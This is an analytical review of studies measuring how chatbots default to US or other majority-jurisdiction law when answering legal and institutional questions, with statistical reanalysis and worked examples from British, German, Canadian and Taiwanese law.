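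| English, "helpful" | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| English, forced choice | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Chinese, no system prompt | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Chinese, "helpful" | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| Chinese, forced choice | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

With no system prompt, 72% of the answers to English prompts either compared countries or stayed general, and with the "helpful" prompt 73% did. Only about a quarter relied on US rules alone. These two conditions are closer to ordinary use than the forced choice is, so quoting the 74.5% alone makes the models look much worse than they are.

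A generic answer is unlikely to be wrong, but it often isn't much use. The statement that most countries tax income progressively may be true, but it doesn't tell anyone what they owe. Answers that compare countries are more informative, but they became less common when Wang and Suresh asked for concise answers. In the Chinese-built models, the share of English answers that compared countries fell from 61.1% to 26.7%, while the generic share rose from 13.3% to 52.2%.

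The forced choice tripled the share of US rules in English answers but hardly changed the share of Chinese rules in Chinese answers. Part of the reason may be that over a third of the unforced answers in English compared countries, while few of those in Chinese did, and a model allowed only one answer has to drop all the countries but one. A general principle also counts as one answer, and 42.9% of the forced answers in Chinese gave one. In unforced answers, the Chinese default was more visible than the US one, at 51.0% against 23.6%.

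The figures suggest that the forced choice reveals a default to the United States rather than creating one. Among English answers that relied on a single place, the US share was 83% with no system prompt, 95% with the "helpful" one and 82% under forced choice. Forcing raised the share of answers that relied on one place from 28% to 91%, but the preference for the United States among those answers stayed about the same. Wang and Suresh therefore treat the condition as a test of commitment. It also gives a fair idea of what a business might get if it set up a chatbot to give short, definite replies.

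### How firm the pattern is

To measure the effect of language, Wang and Suresh define two gaps. Writing p for the share of answers that apply a country's rules,

China gap = p(China | Chinese prompt) − p(China | English prompt)

US gap = p(US | English prompt) − p(US | Chinese prompt)

A gap of zero would mean the prompt's language makes no difference. For the US-built models with no system prompt, the China gap is 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 percentage points.

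The error bars come from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole models and whole prompts instead of single answers. For the US-built models, each round draws four models at random from the four, with replacement, so one model may appear twice and another not at all. It then draws prompts the same way within each subject area, keeping the English and Chinese answers to a prompt together, and recalculates both gaps. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 5,000 rounds.

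| Models | Condition | China gap (95% interval) | US gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-built | No system prompt | 42.5 (17.1 to 65.0) | 28.3 (17.1 to 40.4) |
| US-built | "Helpful" | 44.6 (15.0 to 70.8) | 28.7 (10.8 to 47.5) |
| US-built | Forced choice | 57.9 (20.4 to 84.6) | 69.6 (55.8 to 81.7) |
| Chinese-built | No system prompt | 53.9 (42.2 to 66.1) | 15.0 (5.6 to 24.4) |
| Chinese-built | "Helpful" | 44.4 (27.2 to 60.6) | 17.2 (8.3 to 27.2) |
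| Chinese-built | Forced choice | 45.6 (18.9 to 75.0) | 75.6 (66.7 to 84.4) |

Every interval lies above zero. But drawing with replacement gives only 35 different sets of four from four models, and only 10 sets of three from three models, so the intervals reflect little beyond the variation among these seven models.

Both gaps were also positive in each of the seven models under each of the three conditions. The US gap was more or less uniform across models, but the China gap was much less even. Wang and Suresh recalculated each gap with one model left out, and the missing model's contribution can be worked out from their figures. Under forced choice, the China gap for the four US-built models is 57.9%, or 139 answers out of 240. Without one of those models it is 76.7%, or 138 out of 180, so that model contributed a gap of one answer in 60. Its gap counts as positive, but a single different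 answer would have brought it to zero. The same arithmetic gives 85 points for the US-built model with the largest China gap. The smallest US gap among the four under forced choice is 53 points.

Leaving out a subject area changed the China gap less than leaving out a model did. For US-built models under forced choice, the China gap stayed between 55 and 59 points whichever area was left out. The US gap for the same models ranged from about 67 to 75 points when either an area or a model was left out. The pattern therefore can't be due to a single subject area, such as tax or employment.

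### Chinese-built models also applied US rules

A company's home country evidently does not determine which country's law its model applies. Under forced choice, the Chinese-built models applied US rules to 81.1% of the English prompts, compared with 69.6% for the US-built models. The Chinese-built models applied Chinese rules to one of 180.

The forced-choice results don't establish that Chinese-built models favor US rules more than US-built models do. Without forced choice or a system prompt, the order reverses, with US rules appearing in 16.1% of the Chinese-built models' English answers and 29.2% of the US-built models'. The groups are also very small. Two of the three Chinese-built models are small versions of Qwen, from one company, and the intervals for the two groups' US gaps overlap heavily. Most of the difference under forced choice comes from how often the models turned to some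 third place, which the US-built models did in 21.2% of answers and the Chinese-built ones in 8.9%. Some prompts invite such answers, including one about value-added tax, which the United States doesn't have at the national level, and two about rules on personal data, for which the European Union's regulation is the best-known example.

The result is consistent with the explanation that models of every origin learn the vocabulary of English-language law from much the same American-heavy text. Wang and Suresh don't claim this is the cause, because their audit can't separate the effect of the original corpus from the effects of post-training, the wording of the translations, or hidden instructions that a company adds to its service. The two languages also differ in how much they reveal about the person asking. The Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland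 China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so inferring mainland China from them is a better guess than inferring the United States from English.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with a different design, put 44 factual questions, such as when the tax year ends, to 32 models in 12 languages, with no system prompt and no forced choice. In English, the models again favoured the United States, giving its answers more often than they would if they treated English-speaking countries evenly, and those for South Africa, New Zealand and Australia less often. Across the other 11 languages, half of the outputs contained the US answer, when coincidence would account for 26%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1% to 2% of US answers that Wang and Suresh found in Chinese, because it includes outputs that also gave the local answer. Such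 outputs were the most common pattern, and Wang and Suresh would have labelled many of them "Multiple".

The prompts are the least realistic part of the audit. Someone who has just lost a job is unlikely to type "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". A heading like that may encourage an encyclopedic overview, whereas a person describing her own problem needs a direct answer and often gives a clue to where she lives. Wang and Suresh also ran the prompts at a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates small differences in probability between possible answers. They did not study whether users notice or act on rules from the wrong country.

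### The error rate depends on who asks

An answer based on US law is wrong only for someone whom US law doesn't bind. Let s be the share of English-language askers who live under US law, and q the share of answers that apply it. If the model has no information about where people live, q is the same for all of them, and the share of askers who receive US law that does not bind them is

(1 − s) × q

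Suppose that 30% of the askers (an invented figure) live under US law. If q is 74.5%, the forced-choice rate, the result is 0.70 × 0.745, or about 52%. With no system prompt, q is 23.6% and the result is about 17%.

| Askers living under US law | Wrongly given US law, forced choice | Wrongly given US law, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 21% |
| 30% | 52% | 17% |
| 60% | 30% | 9% |
| 90% | 7% | 2% |

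The model behaves the same way in every row. A company that tested it on its American customers would find few errors, but the same model could give wrong answers to two thirds of the users of a service in Ireland and India.

Always assuming the United States is a reasonable policy for a model that has to guess the user's country. Suppose 30% of users live in the United States, 20% in India, 10% in Britain and 2% in each of twenty other countries. A model that always assumes the United States is right 30% of the time. A model that picks countries at random in proportion to their share of users is right with probability 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 20 × 0.02², or about 15%. Its errors are spread across many countries and partly cancel, but it gives more people the wrong law. Removing the directional bias from the guesses would therefore leave users worse off overall, whereas knowing each user's country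 would help them.

People who live outside the countries where their language dominates fare worse than any of these averages suggest. If a nurse from China who works in Hamburg asks about sick pay in Chinese, the forced-choice rates suggest she will get Chinese rules about half the time. If she asks in English, she will get US rules about three quarters of the time. She will get German rules at most 1% of the time in Chinese and 16% in English, which are the shares for "Other". Wang and Suresh warn against treating language as a stand-in for location, with immigrants, international students and families who keep a heritage language in mind. These users also probably know less about local institutions than their neighbours do, so they are less likely to catch the mistake.

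### What importing US employment law does to the answer

The errors so far share a direction only in that they name the same country. Whether their content is also biased in one direction depends on how that country's rules compare with those elsewhere. One of the 60 prompts concerns "Employment contract rules and termination protections", an area where the United States is unusual. According to the US government's *Termination guidance for employers*, every state except Montana allows "at-will" employment, which means an employer can dismiss someone at any time and for any reason that isn't illegal. Illegal reasons include discrimination by race, sex or age and retaliation against an employee who reports unsafe practices. The National Conference of State Legislatures describes the United States as one of a handful of countries where at-will employment predominates. Most others allow dismissal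 only for cause.

The effect on the average error is easy to see. Let x be the strength of protection against dismissal on some agreed scale, and w the share of askers who live in each country c. If every answer applies US law, the average error is

Σ w_c × (x_US − x_c)

The US rule, at-will employment, is among the least protective of employees, so answers that assume it almost always understate the asker's protection. If no country protects employees less than the United States does, these errors never overstate protection, so they cannot cancel out. If the US rule were in the middle of the range, defaulting to it would understate protection for some askers and overstate it for others, and the average error could be near zero. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer information-seeking questions, uses at-will employment as an example of a US concept that an answer should not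 present as universal.

British law shows the size of the difference. Section 94 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* gives an employee "the right not to be unfairly dismissed by his employer", subject to conditions in later sections, mainly length of service. According to Faegre Drinker's *Unfair Dismissal Reform under the UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the qualifying period for ordinary claims falls from two years to six months on 1 January 2027. A woman in Leeds whose employer dismisses her after three years, with no reason given, may well have a claim. A chatbot that answers from US law would tell her that employers need no reason, and she might let the deadline for a claim pass. If she had worked there for only one year and lost her job in December 2026, the chatbot would be roughly right about her ordinary claim, but for the wrong reason. If she lost her job a few weeks later,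 under the six-month rule, she would lose a claim by relying on the same answer.

Germany's Dismissal Protection Act requires employers to have a reason for dismissal related to the employee personally, the employee's conduct, or urgent business needs, according to the law firm MTH Partner's *Labor Law*. The act excludes most very small firms and employees in their first six months on the job.

In Canada, protection against dismissal depends on whether federal or provincial law covers the employee. Section 240 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985) lets employees who consider their dismissal unjust file a complaint if they have worked continuously for 12 months and no collective agreement covers them. The code applies only to federally regulated employers such as banks, airlines and telecommunications companies, and the law firm site stlawyers.ca notes that managers can't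 use the procedure. Most Canadians work under provincial law, which in much of the country allows dismissal without cause but requires notice or pay in its place. An answer based on US law would greatly understate the protection of a bank clerk, and would also understate that of a shop assistant, though by less.

The direction of the bias holds for protection against dismissal but may differ for other quantities. British tribunals have capped the compensatory award for ordinary unfair dismissal at 52 weeks' pay or £123,543, whichever is lower, and that cap also ends on 1 January 2027. Someone who reads about large American jury awards could overestimate what a British claim is worth while underestimating the chance of having one. Wang and Suresh labelled the country but did not record what their answers said about dismissal, so the understatement is inferred from comparing the laws.

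### US institutions beside familiar values

Canadians are a useful group to study because so much of what they read in English comes from the United States. One experiment examined their situation by giving the free version of ChatGPT 72 prompts that name no country. The prompts covered ten areas of public institutions and one area of values. The researcher ran each prompt five times, for a total of 360 answers, and used whichever model the free service supplied, even when it switched models partway through.

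Answers about institutions frequently relied on US laws, agencies and procedures without identifying them as American. Answers about values consistently stressed community and the public good, which Canadian readers would recognise as their own values. The study argues that these familiar values make it harder to notice that the institutions are foreign. For instance, an answer might praise fairness at work and then refer a reader in Toronto to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

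The study used the unmodified consumer product, so its answers are closer than Wang and Suresh's to what an ordinary person would see. Its claim that familiar values increase trust is conjecture, because the data are chatbot answers and not readers' reactions to them. The 360 answers come from five rounds of 72 prompts, so they amount to far fewer than 360 independent observations. Because the prompts named no country, the communal tone is not evidence that ChatGPT had adapted to Canadians. The model may talk about values this way to everyone, including Americans.

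### Asking where the user is

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the location whenever a question depends on local rules and the user hasn't given one. If it has to answer first, it should briefly outline how the rules differ between places. If it answers for a single country, it should name that country at the start. Wang and Suresh did not test these remedies. Their labels have no category for a reply that asks where the user lives, so the audit can't show how often the models already do this.

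Wang and Suresh acknowledge that the remedies have drawbacks. Repeated questions are tiresome and may be hardest on newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. Outlines that cover several countries make answers long and hard to read.

A rough calculation shows when a question is worth its cost. If a model would otherwise assume the United States, asking pays on average when

cost of the question < (1 − s) × loss from an answer for the wrong country

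If 30% of askers are in the United States, asking which country they mean is worthwhile when the trouble of answering is less than 70% of the loss from getting the wrong country's law. For someone who might miss the deadline on a dismissal claim, typing "England" is trivial. For someone idly curious about how pensions work, it may not be. Americans also have to answer the question, though they would have received the right law anyway. Stating the assumption is less trouble for them, because a first line such as "This describes US law" takes only a second to read. It also gives the woman in Leeds the one fact she needs to reject the answer, though only if she reads it, and she still has to ask again.

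A lawyer would also want to know much more than the user's location. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), legal experts who reviewed chatbot advice criticised the chatbots for answering before understanding the user's situation and aims. A personal injury specialist pointed out that the chatbots did not ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries. Even the country and province can be too little to identify the applicable law. The employment law that covers a bank clerk or a shop assistant in Toronto depends on who employs them, so a chatbot that knew they worked in Ontario would still have to ask about their employer.

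## When the country or the rule is stated: the pull of the more common law

A bank clerk who tells a chatbot where she lives and who employs her leaves it no need to assume a default. Wang and Suresh studied the defaults a model assumes when users omit such details. If those defaults were the only cause of the bias, errors would stop favoring one direction once the user stated her country, and certainly once she pasted in the rule itself. *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, which Doyle and Tucker presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests the stricter case by giving the model the rule.

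### Applying a rule that most states reject

US states often disagree on legal questions. Most enforce reasonable noncompete agreements, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor after leaving, while California and a few others refuse. Doyle and Tucker wrote questions on noncompetes, damages (the money a court awards) and hearsay (a statement made outside court that is offered as evidence that it is true). In each question, they told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, stated one rule and described some facts. The rule was one that most states follow (a majority rule), one that few follow (a minority rule) or a hypothetical one that no state has adopted. For each subject, they wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts whose outcome depended on the rule.

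The models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on hypothetical ones, even though each rule was stated and they didn't need to remember any law. If they had simply applied the stated rule, it wouldn't have mattered how many states follow it.

Models did worse on minority rules than on hypothetical ones, even though minority rules appear in the training text and no statute or textbook contains the hypothetical ones. Unfamiliarity alone would have produced the opposite result. Doyle and Tucker therefore suggest that the more common rules interfere with the minority rules that contradict them.

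Some algebra shows what this requires. Suppose the model answers from the majority rule with probability λ, whatever the prompt states, and otherwise makes ordinary slips at rate s. Where the stated rule and the majority rule lead to different outcomes, its accuracy is roughly

(1 − λ) × (1 − s)

When the stated rule is the majority rule, λ does not reduce accuracy, which is 1 − s. If s is 5% and λ is 20% (both made-up values), accuracy is 95% on majority rules and 76% on the others. But hypothetical rules also contradict the majority rule, so interference explains the ranking only if λ is larger for minority rules than for hypothetical ones. This is plausible because legal texts often discuss a minority rule beside the majority rule it departs from, in the same vocabulary, whereas a hypothetical rule does not appear in those texts. Stating a minority rule may therefore lead the model to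 recall the majority rule.

The minority rules may instead just be harder to apply. A rule that Doyle and Tucker made up for an exam question might well be simpler than one that grew out of decades of litigation. Law students' scores on the same questions would help settle this. The experiment is also small. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score has a standard error of about 13 percentage points on ten sets of facts and about 7 on thirty. The ranking is a good reason to suspect interference, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

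Training text may also push models towards obeying a stated rule. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which compares language models with human judges on which state's law governs a dispute, offers two reasons why models may follow the law more strictly than judges do. Many texts, including textbooks, give an idealised account in which judges follow the law and do not make it, and developers seem to have built in guardrails to the same effect. But a model could be willing to follow a minority state's law and still apply the majority's version of it by mistake.

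### Equal accuracy, different lean

A lower score on minority rules shows an accuracy gap, but it is evidence of directional error only if the errors go in the same direction. The law on contractual penalties illustrates the difference, because applying the common-law rule in Germany has a predictable effect.

English and US courts refuse to enforce a contract term that merely punishes a party for breaking the contract. In England, since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in Cavendish Square v Makdessi, a term fails if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. For sales of goods in the United States, section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code makes an unreasonably large agreed sum void as a penalty, and the injured party can then recover only its actual loss. German law, by contrast, treats penalties as generally valid under sections 339 to 345 of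 the Civil Code. Section 343 lets a court reduce a disproportionate penalty to a reasonable amount if the debtor asks, but section 348 of the Commercial Code removes that protection from merchants who promise a penalty in the course of business.

Suppose a freelance designer in Cologne negotiates a contract that requires her to pay EUR 20,000 if she delivers late. She delivers late through her own fault, which costs her client EUR 4,000. A German court might reduce the penalty to, say, EUR 10,000. If a model applies the common-law rule, its answer will be that the clause is unenforceable and she owes EUR 4,000, which is EUR 6,000 too little. If the debtor is a trading company, which gets no reduction under section 343, the same answer is EUR 16,000 too low.

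Write L for the client's loss and R for the penalty after any reduction. German law lets the client claim the penalty plus any loss beyond it, so the debtor owes whichever of L and R is larger. The common-law answer is L, and the error is

L − max(L, R)

This is never positive, so errors of this kind favour the debtor and can't cancel each other out. That holds for negotiated penalties that a common-law court would refuse to enforce, when the debtor is at fault. It can fail in other cases. German courts strike out excessive penalties in standard terms, so the debtor owes L in both systems. A debtor who was not at fault usually owes nothing in Germany but may owe damages in England, so the common-law answer would be too high. An English court may also enforce in full a clause that a German court would reduce.

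Two models might each answer 60 of 100 German penalty questions correctly. One puts the debt too low 20 times and too high 20 times, while the other puts it too low 36 times and too high 4 times. They have the same accuracy, but only the second is biased toward low answers.

Telling the two models apart requires a table of their wrong answers. In multiple-choice tests, it also helps to ask about both countries. A model that gives the English rule for Germany far more often than the German rule for England is biased towards English law. If it makes both mistakes equally often, it is confusing the two countries' laws without favouring either. Questions with only two possible outcomes are less useful, because any wrong answer is the one the other rule would give. On a hearsay question where the only issue is whether the court admits the statement, a careless slip and a pull towards the majority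 rule produce the same answer.

### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots invent or misstate the law of a named city. They took 100 problems about housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, removed words that revealed the location, and set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each had to answer the problem, cite a provision and summarise it, ten times for each city. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, compared the most frequent response with the actual law.

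The summary was at least partly wrong in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, and it contained serious errors in 24%, 37% and 46%. The models made up a whole statute in only 0.5% of answers. Their typical error was to cite a real act but give a section that doesn't exist or a summary that doesn't match the act.

Curran and colleagues suspect that models are less accurate on laws that fewer people write about, and their Australian results fit this. The models summarised the Fair Work Act, which covers the whole country, incorrectly 39% of the time. The Residential Tenancies Act applies only in New South Wales, a state of about 8 million people, and the models cited it 32 times but never summarised it correctly.

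Other things differ between the cities. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, so the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, against 78 for London. Naming the right statute is easier when there are fewer to choose from. The Reddit forum also has mostly American users, who may bring problems for which American law has a ready answer.

The lawyers did not record which jurisdiction's law a wrong summary resembled. California gives a landlord 21 days to return a tenant's deposit. If a model gave the same period for Sydney, the lawyers would label the answer a "major hallucination", just as they would an arbitrary number. The study therefore shows that accuracy differs between the three cities, but not whether the errors for Sydney lean towards California law.

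Australian lawyers believe that such errors lean towards bigger countries. The law firm Allens, which runs its own benchmark on Australian law, lists "cross-jurisdiction infection" from larger jurisdictions among the problems that remained after models improved on their 2024 results. Its view is useful because its lawyers would recognise English or American law in an Australian answer. But Allens reports this as a headline finding without a count, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from foreign law. The models it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones.

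### China, California and Germany

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same facts under the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the guardian ratifies it, and in Germany on whether the legal representative consents. In California, the contract may stand unless the minor cancels it. The benchmark has 6,149 questions covering 55 such issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. The wrong options include rules that are correct in a different jurisdiction, the reverse of the correct conclusion and rules applied too broadly.

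In the simplest of the three tasks, the model answers for one named jurisdiction. In the joint task, it picks one option that gives the conclusions for all three jurisdictions. In the matching task, it assigns each jurisdiction a conclusion from a common pool. The table gives the percentage correct for six of the 17 models.

| Model | China | California | Germany | Joint task | Matching task, all three right | Correct matches per failed item |
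|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.1 | 85.7 | 72.7 | 86.6 | 30.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.8 | 97.4 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 89.6 | 57.1 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 0.9 |

When a question names one jurisdiction, the strongest models make almost no errors, so there are very few that could lean toward another jurisdiction's law. This is partly because Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had all agreed, and then tested newer versions of the same models. Weaker models did show a gap between jurisdictions. German law was harder than Chinese or Californian law for 15 of the 17 models, and Qwen3-8B got only 57% of the German questions right. The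 gap doesn't simply follow the amount of English in the training text, because Chinese law was at least as easy as Californian law for most of the models. Thirteen of the 17 models are Chinese-built, and a Chinese model drafted the questions.

In the matching task, even GPT-5.6 fell below 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the right conclusions but fail to match them to the right legal systems. The last column of the table complicates this. It shows the average number of correct matches per failed item, which is calculated from their percentages on the assumption that all of them cover the same items. A model that swapped the rules of Germany and California would still get China right, so it would score 1 on that item. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.7, so it usually missed just one jurisdiction. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.2, so when they failed, they nearly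 always missed all three. That looks more like trouble with the task, such as its answer format, than a pull towards any one country's law.

The wrong options could be used to test direction properly, by comparing how often models choose California's rule for a German question with how often they choose Germany's rule for a California question. Yang and colleagues report how often the models were right, but not which wrong options they chose.

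### An inheritance question from Taiwan

Taiwan's civil law draws heavily on German and Japanese law. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 16,493 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's official examinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 81.0%, ahead of GPT-5 at 76.7%. Llama-Taiwan-70B, a model trained on Taiwanese material, scored 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for the far larger Llama-3.1-405B. The benchmark includes no other country's exams, so these scores can't establish an accuracy gap between jurisdictions, let alone a pull toward another country's law.

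Chen and colleagues break down the wrong answers to one question. A widowed parent gave one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to support his business, then died leaving 3 million in cash. How much does the student son inherit? Article 1173 of Taiwan's Civil Code treats the business gift as an advance on the inheritance, but not the study money. The estate to divide is therefore 4.5 million, or 2.25 million for each son. The son with the business has already had 1.5 million of his share, so he gets another 0.75 million and his brother gets 2.25 million.

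All 13 models got this wrong. Eleven answered 1.5 million and two answered 0.75 million, so all of them gave the student too little. An equal split of the cash, 1.5 million each, would normally be right in England, where such gifts are no longer deducted when there is no will. It would also be right in the many US states that require written evidence that a gift was an advance. The 1.5 million answers may therefore reflect the common law, but a model would also reach that sum if it overlooked both gifts or wrongly counted both as advances. Chen and colleagues also picked the question because every model had failed it. Showing that models import a foreign rule would require many such questions on which that rule and the obvious shortcut lead to different sums.

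A translation test gives a weaker hint. When Chen and colleagues put the 2024 questions into English, GPT-4o's overall accuracy barely changed. It improved on Taiwan's law requiring officials to declare their property, which draws on American models, and got worse in areas with local numerical thresholds, such as tax. Chen and colleagues credit the improvement to closely matching legal terms. One would also expect this pattern if English wording made GPT-4o more likely to apply American rules, which would help where Taiwan had copied them and hurt elsewhere.

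### Whose rule do the wrong answers match?

*Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) tested models on 153 policy facts about named US jurisdictions and, unlike the accuracy studies, counted how often a wrong answer was another jurisdiction's value. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly gave another jurisdiction's value on 25 items and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 10. Under the strictest check, the counts were 15 and 8, or about 10% and 5% of the items. Naming the state evidently does not stop substitution, even in recent models.

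Most of the work in such a count is excluding coincidences. If a model gives Ohio's old figure and Indiana's current figure is the same, a careless count will treat the answer as borrowed from Indiana. The count would have been three to five times as high if it had not excluded answers that matched the asked state's own past values or alternative ways of reporting them. Substitutions show a directional bias only if the borrowed figures are mostly too high or mostly too low.

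A large accuracy gap between two laws can exist with little sign that models borrow from the more common one. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of a data-protection law covers a given matter. They were right 94% to 100% of the time for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law. Asking in Arabic or English made no consistent difference. Alrajeh tested whether the models were giving GDPR article numbers for the Saudi law by asking about rights that only the GDPR contains, such as the right to move one's data to another company, which is in its Article 20. No model used the GDPR number in any of the 15 responses. Wrong citations tended to be near misses within the Saudi law or to repeat a few of its articles, such as Article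 13, which was wrongly cited 12 times.

Fifteen responses is a small sample. If the true rate of borrowing were 18%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 15 responses. The count also covers only article numbers, so it misses answers that attach a Saudi article number to a European right that Saudi law lacks. A user in Riyadh would still come away from such an answer believing she had that right, although in these tests the question had already suggested it.

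The familiar rule may also be an older rule of the same country. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law. On basic doctrines such as offer and acceptance, they got 80% to 100% right. On ten cases about specific relief (court orders other than damages, such as an order to carry out a contract) and its 2018 reform, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The reform generally requires judges to order performance of the contract, which had been at their discretion, so an answer based on the old law would tend to understate what the wronged party can demand. The paper suggests that older precedents may outweigh the newer statute, but notes that this can't be established without seeing inside the models. The direction of the errors is easier to check, by counting how many of the 12 wrong answers would have been right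 before 2018.

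## How often real questions get a US-specific answer, and what search and location data change

Researchers and examiners wrote most of the questions in the audits so far, so those audits can't show how often ordinary users run into a US default. *WildSEEK* takes its questions from what users typed in four collections of chatbot conversations, recorded between 2023 and 2025. Some users, for example, had agreed to be logged in return for free access to ChatGPT, and others had donated their prompts to a survey.

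The researchers selected English questions on sensitive subjects, where a bad answer could do real damage, and labelled 3,077 of them by hand. Of these, 888 were about money and work, 760 about health, 539 about morals, relationships and religion, and 247 about law. The researchers put the questions to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all widely used in spring 2026.

### The test for US bias

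Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged the answers using a written rubric. It first checked whether the question indicated a country. It classified questions that mentioned a US state, Medicare or a W-2 tax form as American, and those that mentioned "NHS" or "Universal Credit" as British. If a question had no such cue, it recorded the country as unknown.

The judge then looks for signs that the answer defaults to the US, such as presenting American agencies as the main authorities, treating American licences or insurance schemes as standard, or giving dollar amounts, like the $250,000 limit on insured bank deposits, as if they applied everywhere.

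An answer that relies on US rules still passes if it says prominently that they are American or tells the user to check the local ones. It fails if the question gives no country and the answer uses US institutions, figures or rules without saying so. One example in the paper is the question "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" The answer lists the IRS and the Department of Veterans Affairs and recommends USAJOBS.gov, the US government's job site.

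That answer would serve an American well, so the failure rate measures undeclared defaults rather than errors. It may also miss some errors. If someone asks about British benefits and gets American rules, the answer meets neither the rubric's definition of a pass nor its definition of a failure, which requires the country to be unknown.

### About one answer in eleven

Without web search, 9.1% of the answers failed. The rate was 9.9% for factual questions and 8.7% for analytical ones, which ask for advice, comparison or judgement. The paper also gives an average of 9.3%, which weights the two types equally. On the other five criteria, such as flattery and missing disclaimers, answers to analytical questions did worse.

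These rates are far below the 74.5% that Wang and Suresh found when they forced models to give a single answer in English. Their unforced figure of 23.6% is a fairer comparison, and much of the remaining gap comes from differences in the questions. Their prompts were all about institutions that differ between countries, whereas a real question like "Foods high in protein" has the same answer everywhere. Other real questions include the country, like one about value-added tax on a shopping list in the Philippines. The scoring differs too, since Wang and Suresh counted an answer as American even if it was explicitly labeled as a description of US law.

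The two results are compatible. If models use an undeclared US default on 23.6% of the questions that depend on a country, an overall rate of 9.1% implies that about 39% of all the questions depend on one. That share is plausible because money, law and politics make up 43% of the set, though many questions about money, such as how to avoid mistakes in a job interview, hardly depend on the country. A breakdown of the US-bias rate by subject would settle whether the estimate is right, but *WildSEEK* does not give one.

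The rate is lower still as a share of all prompts. The researchers trained classifiers on their labelled questions and ran them on more than 1.8 million prompts. About 40% of the prompts asked for information, and 37% of those were on sensitive subjects, or about 15% of all prompts. If 9.1% of the answers to these fail, that is 1.3% of all answers, plus any failures elsewhere. But legal questions, such as those from someone who has just been dismissed from a job, are only about 2.3% of the requests for information, so models could get most of them wrong without changing the overall figure much.

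### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.4-mini makes mistakes in both directions. Its precision is the share of flagged answers that really are biased, and its recall is the share of biased answers that it flags. *WildSEEK* puts these at 0.87 and 0.75 overall, based on 222 answers that people had also labelled. If those values held for US bias, the judge would flag 93 of every 1,000 answers and be right about 81 of them. The 81 would be 75% of all the biased answers, so there would be 108 in total, or 10.8%. As a formula,

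true rate = observed rate × precision / recall

The values do not hold for US bias. The paper's appendix gives that criterion a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.82, which turns 9.3% into 8.2%. (The appendix also credits the overall 0.87 and 0.75 to a rival judge, Qwen3.6-27B, which the researchers rejected. It gives GPT-5.4-mini 0.80 and 0.84.)

Even the 8.2% is uncertain, because the published figures appear to be averages over biased and acceptable answers, while the formula requires the figures for biased answers alone. The published figures are also based on only 31 answers. One set of counts that reproduces them has 5 biased answers, of which the judge correctly flagged 4, and 26 acceptable answers, of which it wrongly flagged 4. At that rate, the judge would flag about 15% of answers even if none were biased, but it flagged only 9.3% of the full set.

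A better correction uses the judge's error rates on each kind of answer, because precision changes with how common bias is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let q₁ be the share of biased answers that the judge flags and q₀ the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

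observed = q₁ × true + (1 − q₀) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ at 0.8, the result depends heavily on the false alarms.

| Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | True rate if the judge flags 9.3% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.6% |
| 2% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 5.7% |
| 8% | 1.8% |

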